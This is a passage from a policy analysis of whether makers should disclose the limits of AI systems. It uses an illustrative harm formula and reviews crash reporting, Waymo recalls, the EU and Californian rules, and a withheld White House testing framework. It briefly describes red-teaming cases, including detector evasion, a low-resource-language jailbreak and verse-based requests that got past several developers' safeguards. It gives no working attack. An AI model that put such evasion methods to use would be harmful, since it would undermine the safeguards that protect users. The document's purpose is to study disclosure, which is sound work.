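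Suppose the maker keeps the limit secret, a timely repair is unlikely (*f* = 0.1), and more users stray outside the limit (*M* = 20). The expected harm then depends on *p*, the chance that opponents learn the limit anyway. If *p* is 60%, the expected harm is 74 and publishing is better, but if *p* is 10%, the expected harm is 29 and secrecy is better. The two choices are equally harmful when *p* is one-third.

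The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Harm if published | Harm if secret, p = 0.1 | Harm if secret, p = 0.6 | Publishing is better when secret p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 29 | 74 | 33% |
| Publicity makes a timely repair 80% likely | 23 | 29 | 74 | 3% |
| The maker repairs just as well in secret (f = 0.5) | 50 | 25 | 50 | 60% |
| The maker can warn all users privately (M = 5) | 50 | 14 | 59 | 50% |
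| A successful attack does ten times the harm | 455 | 110 | 560 | 48% |
| Nobody can fix the limit (f = 0) | 95 | 30 | 80 | 75% |

The answer depends heavily on whether publicity leads to repairs. Anderson gives some reason to think it does, since vendors often kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only when forced to, for example by television coverage. But publicity doesn't guarantee repairs. One vendor that Anderson's team had warned before publishing spent the whole grace period arguing about which department was to blame. A maker that would repair its system just as quickly in secret has a much weaker reason to publish.

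Armies and carmakers can reach different answers on whether to publish limits, partly because armies can more easily warn users privately. An army knows who operates its weapons and can brief them in confidence, while a carmaker would have to tell millions of drivers, and the secret would soon leak. Even an army can't count on a warning staying private if it has to reach thousands of soldiers. Kerckhoffs made much the same point about code dictionaries.

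The formula also leaves out timing. Suppose opponents have a 5% chance of learning a secret each month. The chance that they know it reaches one-third after about eight months, so secrecy could be the better choice for a system used for six months but the worse one for a system used for ten years. Secrecy also allows time for repairs, which is the idea behind coordinated disclosure.

Evidence about real software flaws supports part of the case for secrecy. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that became public in full with flaws whose finders disclosed them in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. But the paper compared two kinds of disclosure, so it doesn't show how either compares with permanent secrecy.

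The formula treats *A* as fixed, but publication could change it. A flaw known to a thousand people may lead to many attacks instead of one. But users who know about a limit might prepare for an attack and suffer less from it. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for an AI system, so the formula is more useful for identifying why two people disagree than for settling who is right.

### Three levels of detail

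A maker doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, made this complaint about Swire's article, pointing out that supporters of disclosure don't want to disclose every detail. For an AI system, a maker could publish:

- **The tested conditions**, such as the languages, weather or speeds that the tests covered.
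- **Measured failures outside them**, such as how often a model gives harmful answers in a language its safety training left out.
- **A working attack**, such as the exact input or pattern that causes the failure.

Publishing the tested conditions mostly benefits honest users. A driver who knows that nobody tested a system in snow can turn it off when it snows. An opponent learns which conditions weren't tested, but not whether the system fails in them. That can still be enough to defeat the system. The Marines in the DARPA exercise knew only how engineers had trained the detector, and they worked out how to evade it.

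Publishing measured failures saves opponents the work of finding them. It also gives customers a reason to complain and outside researchers a result to check, so it probably does the most to get the failures fixed. Publishing a working attack gives honest users little extra help. Other engineers can use the attack to confirm that a fix works, but the maker can share it with them privately. Publishing it also helps the least skilled attackers most. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about publishing code.

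The formula can compare these levels, again with invented numbers. This time, opponents have a 30% chance of learning the limit if the maker publishes nothing. Each row adds to the one above.

| What the maker publishes | p | f | M | Expected harm | Expected harm if nobody can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 47 | 50 |
| Tested conditions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 | 40 | 48 |
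| Measured failures as well | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 35 | 65 |
| A working attack as well | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 95 |

With these numbers, publishing everything is slightly worse than publishing nothing, but publishing everything short of the working attack is better than either. If nobody can fix the limit, publishing only the tested conditions is best, by a small margin. Different numbers would change the ranking. People who argue about "disclosure" in general can easily miss a middle option that both sides would accept.

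### Limits that nobody can fix

Some limits can't be repaired, at least in the system already in use. A camera can't see through thick fog, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. These are the hardest cases because the main security argument for publishing is that it leads to repairs. When no repair is possible, publishing mostly helps honest users, and in the first comparison it is better than not publishing only if opponents have more than a 75% chance of learning the limit anyway.

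Shapiro and Siegel studied a similar problem for governments, which must decide whether to publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary of that work, the effect on security depends on how likely attackers are to have the information already (roughly *p* in the formula) and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses (roughly *f*). A government that can't fix a plant's weaknesses loses one of the two reasons to publish them.

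Secrecy has risks too. A maker can keep an unfixable limit secret for a while, but can't make opponents forget it once they learn it. At a 5% chance of discovery each month, the probability of discovery, *p*, passes 75% after a little over two years, and many cars and weapons stay in service far longer than that. Meanwhile, the people relying on the system would be unable to protect themselves. The owner of a building with a master-key system can't patch its locks, but if they know about the weakness, they can replace the locks or stop keeping valuables behind them.

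"Fix" may therefore be too narrow a word. The operator of a car with a weak camera can raise *f* without repairing the camera by adding another sensor, restricting where the car drives or taking it off the road, but the operator has to know about the weakness first. If the maker can reach every operator privately, it can get much of this benefit without telling the public. Otherwise, keeping the limit secret means deciding for users that they should accept a risk they don't know about.

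## What do current rules and practices make public?

Regulators usually learn more about an AI system's limits than the public does, but the reasons for withholding details from the public vary. US car companies can keep parts of their crash reports private as business secrets, while the White House relies heavily on national security to justify withholding its framework for testing AI models. European and Californian rules allow redactions for both reasons. There is little evidence on which approach makes systems safer, partly because researchers would often need the withheld details to find out.

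### What carmakers tell the public

In the United States, companies have a lot of freedom in how they describe a driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) to the public. In 2017 the car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), encouraged developers to publish voluntary safety assessments. *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020), a voluntary industry guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, suggests that a company identify the roads its cars will use, describe them, list the constraints on driving there and summarize the result in a narrative. The guide also defines terms for weather, road surfaces and other conditions, so that companies mean the same thing by them.

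The consortium argues that makers have to provide this description because nobody else can work out a car's complete ODD by testing it. That is probably true, but an opponent needs to find only one condition in which the cars fail, and can look for it by experiment. A city planning roadworks needs to know how the cars will handle that particular condition. Withholding the ODD therefore probably harms honest users more than it hinders opponents.

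### What companies can remove from crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), from July, still treats this amendment as the latest version.

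The amendment eased reporting somewhat. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the old one-day deadline is gone. Makers of driver-assistance systems also no longer have to report a crash just because the car was towed away, according to the consumer group Consumer Reports. NHTSA explained that some types of crash had seldom led it to investigate further.

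The amendment did not change what companies can hide. They may still claim confidentiality for three answers:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the car was inside its ODD at the time
- the written account of the crash

NHTSA receives all three in full and publishes the rest of the report. If a company claims confidentiality for the ODD answer, the public version shows a redaction notice instead of a yes or no. In the written account, the company must mark the particular passages it wants removed.

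The basis for all of this is commercial confidentiality, not security. *Secrets on the Road*, a note by the law firm Jones Day on the original 2021 order, warned companies that they could lose their trade secrets through careless reporting, and listed competitors, former employees and government oversight as threats. NHTSA can reject a claim of confidentiality, or release a valid trade secret if it decides that the public interest in a safety defect matters more.

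A rival with hundreds of these reports could start to map where a company's operational design domain (ODD) ends, because they describe the road and the weather as well as giving a yes or no about the ODD. A single yes or no hardly looks like a trade secret on its own. An adversary could build the same map, which would be a security argument for redaction, but NHTSA's order relies on a different one.

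A crash inside the ODD suggests that the company's testing missed something, while a crash outside it suggests that the car or its driver ignored a limit. Without knowing which crashes happened inside the ODD, the public can't tell which problem is more common. It also can't tell how often drivers take a car beyond its limits, which would be some of the best available evidence on whether companies explain those limits well enough.

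*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teslas in two fatal US crashes were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. The public therefore can't tell whether the cars stopped as a fallback, because of a fault or because of something the driver did, each of which would call for a different repair. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in federal records and raised the same difficulty about what the public can learn from them.

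Tesla redacts some information but not all of it. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a public account of a robotaxi that drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas at about 29 mph. But when NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about its new Cybercab, the public version of the answers contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

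Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". It cites a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey in which 89% of Americans said companies should have to report self-driving crashes to regulators. This is strong support for reporting to regulators, but it doesn't show that people want the reports published in full.

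### Waymo's recalls

Recall notices are more informative because a company has to describe the defect publicly. Waymo has filed several since 2025, and the repairs were at different stages when it filed them.

| Date filed | Weakness | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | On every affected car since 26 December 2024 |
| 10 December 2025 | Moving off while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or stop arm out | On every affected car |
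| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads | Temporary restrictions only |

The first case is the best documented. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a recall of 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of them. Waymo released new software on 7 November 2024, had it on the whole fleet by 26 December, and filed the recall four and a half months after that.

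An opponent who read the filing would therefore have learned of a weakness that Waymo had already mostly repaired. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. It also left the field for the cause blank. Repairing a weakness before disclosing it is close to the ideal order, and this was easier for Waymo than for most carmakers because it owns all the cars and didn't need customers to do anything.

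But the problem was public before the filing. NHTSA mentioned gates and chains when it opened its investigation on 13 May 2024, more than seven months before the repair reached every car. Nobody is known to have used a chain to attack a Waymo in that time. This is only mildly reassuring, because a chain across a road can easily damage an ordinary car too, so the notice gave vandals little reason to pick a Waymo.

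It is unclear whether NHTSA's investigation prompted the repair. Waymo says its own safety process had already identified the problem and that updates were in progress when the investigation began. That may well be true, but a company would also have good reasons to say it, so the case is weak evidence either way on whether publicity gets flaws fixed.

The school-bus filing, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also came after the repair. But Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooding, described the weakness while NHTSA still listed the final remedy as under development. By 20 April, Waymo had updated its maps and tightened the weather conditions in which its cars could drive, so it narrowed the ODD before it told the public why. Narrowing the ODD before disclosure is a useful option for a maker that can't repair a limit quickly. Publishing this limit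 carried little risk because opponents can't easily flood a road.

In July 2026, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) disclosed that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The report explains more about why the cars fail than the gates-and-chains filing did. This detail helps other engineers check their own systems, but it could also help adversaries, who can imitate roadworks more easily than gates and chains. No attack based on any of these filings is publicly known.

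### What AI developers have to disclose

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring makers to describe the conditions under which they have validated an AI system. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must give instructions to the organisations that deploy it. The instructions must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and validated, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. Many providers must also enter the instructions in a public EU database, though not for systems used in law enforcement, migration or border control. Adversaries will therefore often be able to read about limits that were described for customers.

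This duty covers few of the systems that opponents are known to have tested. The Act exempts purely military AI and leaves most rules for cars to separate vehicle laws. A general chatbot doesn't usually count as high-risk unless someone deploys it for a high-risk purpose. The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until as late as December 2027.

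A different part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can use the EU's 2025 code of practice to comply with it. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of these models. They publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out anything that would undermine their safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

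California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each release. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than silent omission because readers at least learn that something is missing and whether the reason is commercial or about security.

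The Californian report must list the languages a model supports and its intended uses. But a model can support a language in which nobody has tested its refusals, so even an accurate, complete list could mislead a customer about which languages the safeguards work in. Larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, but these summaries cover only a small share of the ways a model can fail.

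OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 disclosed that the company had tested the model's safety measures mainly in English, but withheld the architecture and training methods, citing competition and safety. Similarly, outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI now publish how much time or money it took to get past a model's safeguards but withhold the working attack. Outsiders still can't see which contexts a developer's safety training covered.

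### The White House's unpublished testing framework

The US government has gone further by withholding the rules for its tests as well as some of the results. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release. The order classified the method for measuring a model's hacking abilities and the threshold at which a model is covered, but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials still decided to show the framework only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August.

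The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. Its refusal letter of 30 October covered all 30 records officials had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the exemptions officials claimed.

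| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" | 46 | National security; the cybersecurity law; commercial confidentiality |

There is a fairly clear security case for withholding the messages, because they name organisations with early access to powerful models, and someone who wanted to steal or misuse a model could try to break into one of them. There is also a reasonable case for withholding the hacking tests, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. But officials didn't claim that releasing the draft order would harm national security, and they cited it as the record of the framework's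 legal basis.

The framework is the hardest to judge without reading it. It apparently describes a procedure, so it may not reveal where any particular model fails. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the public needs to see it because the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, without congressional oversight. This argument concerns abuse of power more than safety, and it would apply even if secrecy made the tests more secure. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

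The government also appears to have stopped publishing some test results. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates leading models. Gizmodo, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to keep testing but stop releasing its findings. The Republican senator Ted Budd raised these reports in a June letter to two White House officials (Budd, 2026). *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) emphasises CAISI's work on vulnerabilities in Chinese models.

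Publishing an evaluation that describes vulnerabilities in Chinese models would warn American companies that use those models. But attackers could read the same evaluation, and companies may keep running a vulnerable version for years because many Chinese models have open weights.

### Public policy, secret results

Military AI follows an older pattern, in which the policy, Directive 3000.09, is public and the test results are mostly secret. The Pentagon says little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, let alone how they performed. Maven's accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published, and the 25% figure for the Air Force's targeting program comes from a general's remarks.

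Figures that emerge this way are easy to misread. A later news report, for example, presented the general's test figure as accuracy in real conditions. An official summary that stated the test conditions would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have shown an enemy which conditions to recreate. Secrecy is harder to justify for results from a retired prototype, because an enemy can no longer attack it.

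### Telling different people different amounts

One compromise is to give regulators and testers the full detail, operators the limits they need to use a system safely, and the public a summary. Current rules already do parts of this.

| Rule or practice | Who gets the fullest version | What the public gets | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports | NHTSA | The report without up to three answers | Trade secrecy |
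| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Regulators, on request | Often the instructions given to customers | Commercial confidentiality; law enforcement |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | A summary, where necessary | Safety measures; commercial confidentiality |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, which must keep it | A report with its redactions explained | Trade secrecy; security; public safety |
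| White House framework | Agencies and participating companies | No official text | National security; a cybersecurity law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| US autonomous weapons | Pentagon testers and officials | The policy | Military secrecy |

The compromise depends on the people with the most access knowing more than everyone else, and sometimes they don't. Under the US crash-reporting order, a company has to report only the crashes it has learned about. Consumer Reports points to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars, but not in a way designed to report crashes. It learned of one death two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when federal investigators called. Even with full access to Ford's files, NHTSA would not have learned of either crash any sooner. Consumer Reports wants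 any company that can monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes and report them.

Companies can also limit what regulators are free to share. In 2022 Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to keep parts of its permit application out of the public record, and the court let it redact them. *Finding the Balance Between Protecting Trade Secrets and Public Safety Disclosures*, a February 2026 article by the law firm Fenwick, discusses ways to avoid such disputes, such as having regulators test the cars themselves and judge the results without publishing any designs. This would give the public an independent check, but it would require skilled staff and money. Regulators would also still need the maker's description if the industry's guide is right that outsiders can't find a car's complete ODD by testing.

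The article's other proposal is to let companies leave confidential information out of their applications. That would prevent leaks, but the regulator would then know little more than the public, which defeats the purpose of having tiers.

Sharing full details with more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 organisations and about 63% with 100. A government that wants many testers to examine a weakness therefore has to plan for it becoming public.

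Smaller AI companies have complained that they can't read the White House framework, Fortune (2026) reports. The framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". A company near that threshold has to guess whether it will be covered, while its larger competitors have seen the text.

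Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and the public later, once there has been time for a fix. AI researchers often do this already. Yong and colleagues warned OpenAI about GPT-4's weakness in Zulu, and Sato and colleagues warned companies that use lidar. Choosing how long to wait is difficult. In ordinary software, 90 days is a common limit. Counted from the start of NHTSA's investigation into Waymo's collisions with gates and chains, that limit would have expired in August 2024, more than four months before every Waymo had the new software. A company can often patch a hosted chatbot much faster than that, but no deadline is long enough for an open-weight model already in use.

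A weakness that many developers share is even harder to disclose. Requests written as verse worked to some degree against models from nine developers. A researcher who wanted to warn all nine before publishing would have to trust each of them with the details, then either wait for the slowest to fix the problem or publish while some models were still vulnerable.
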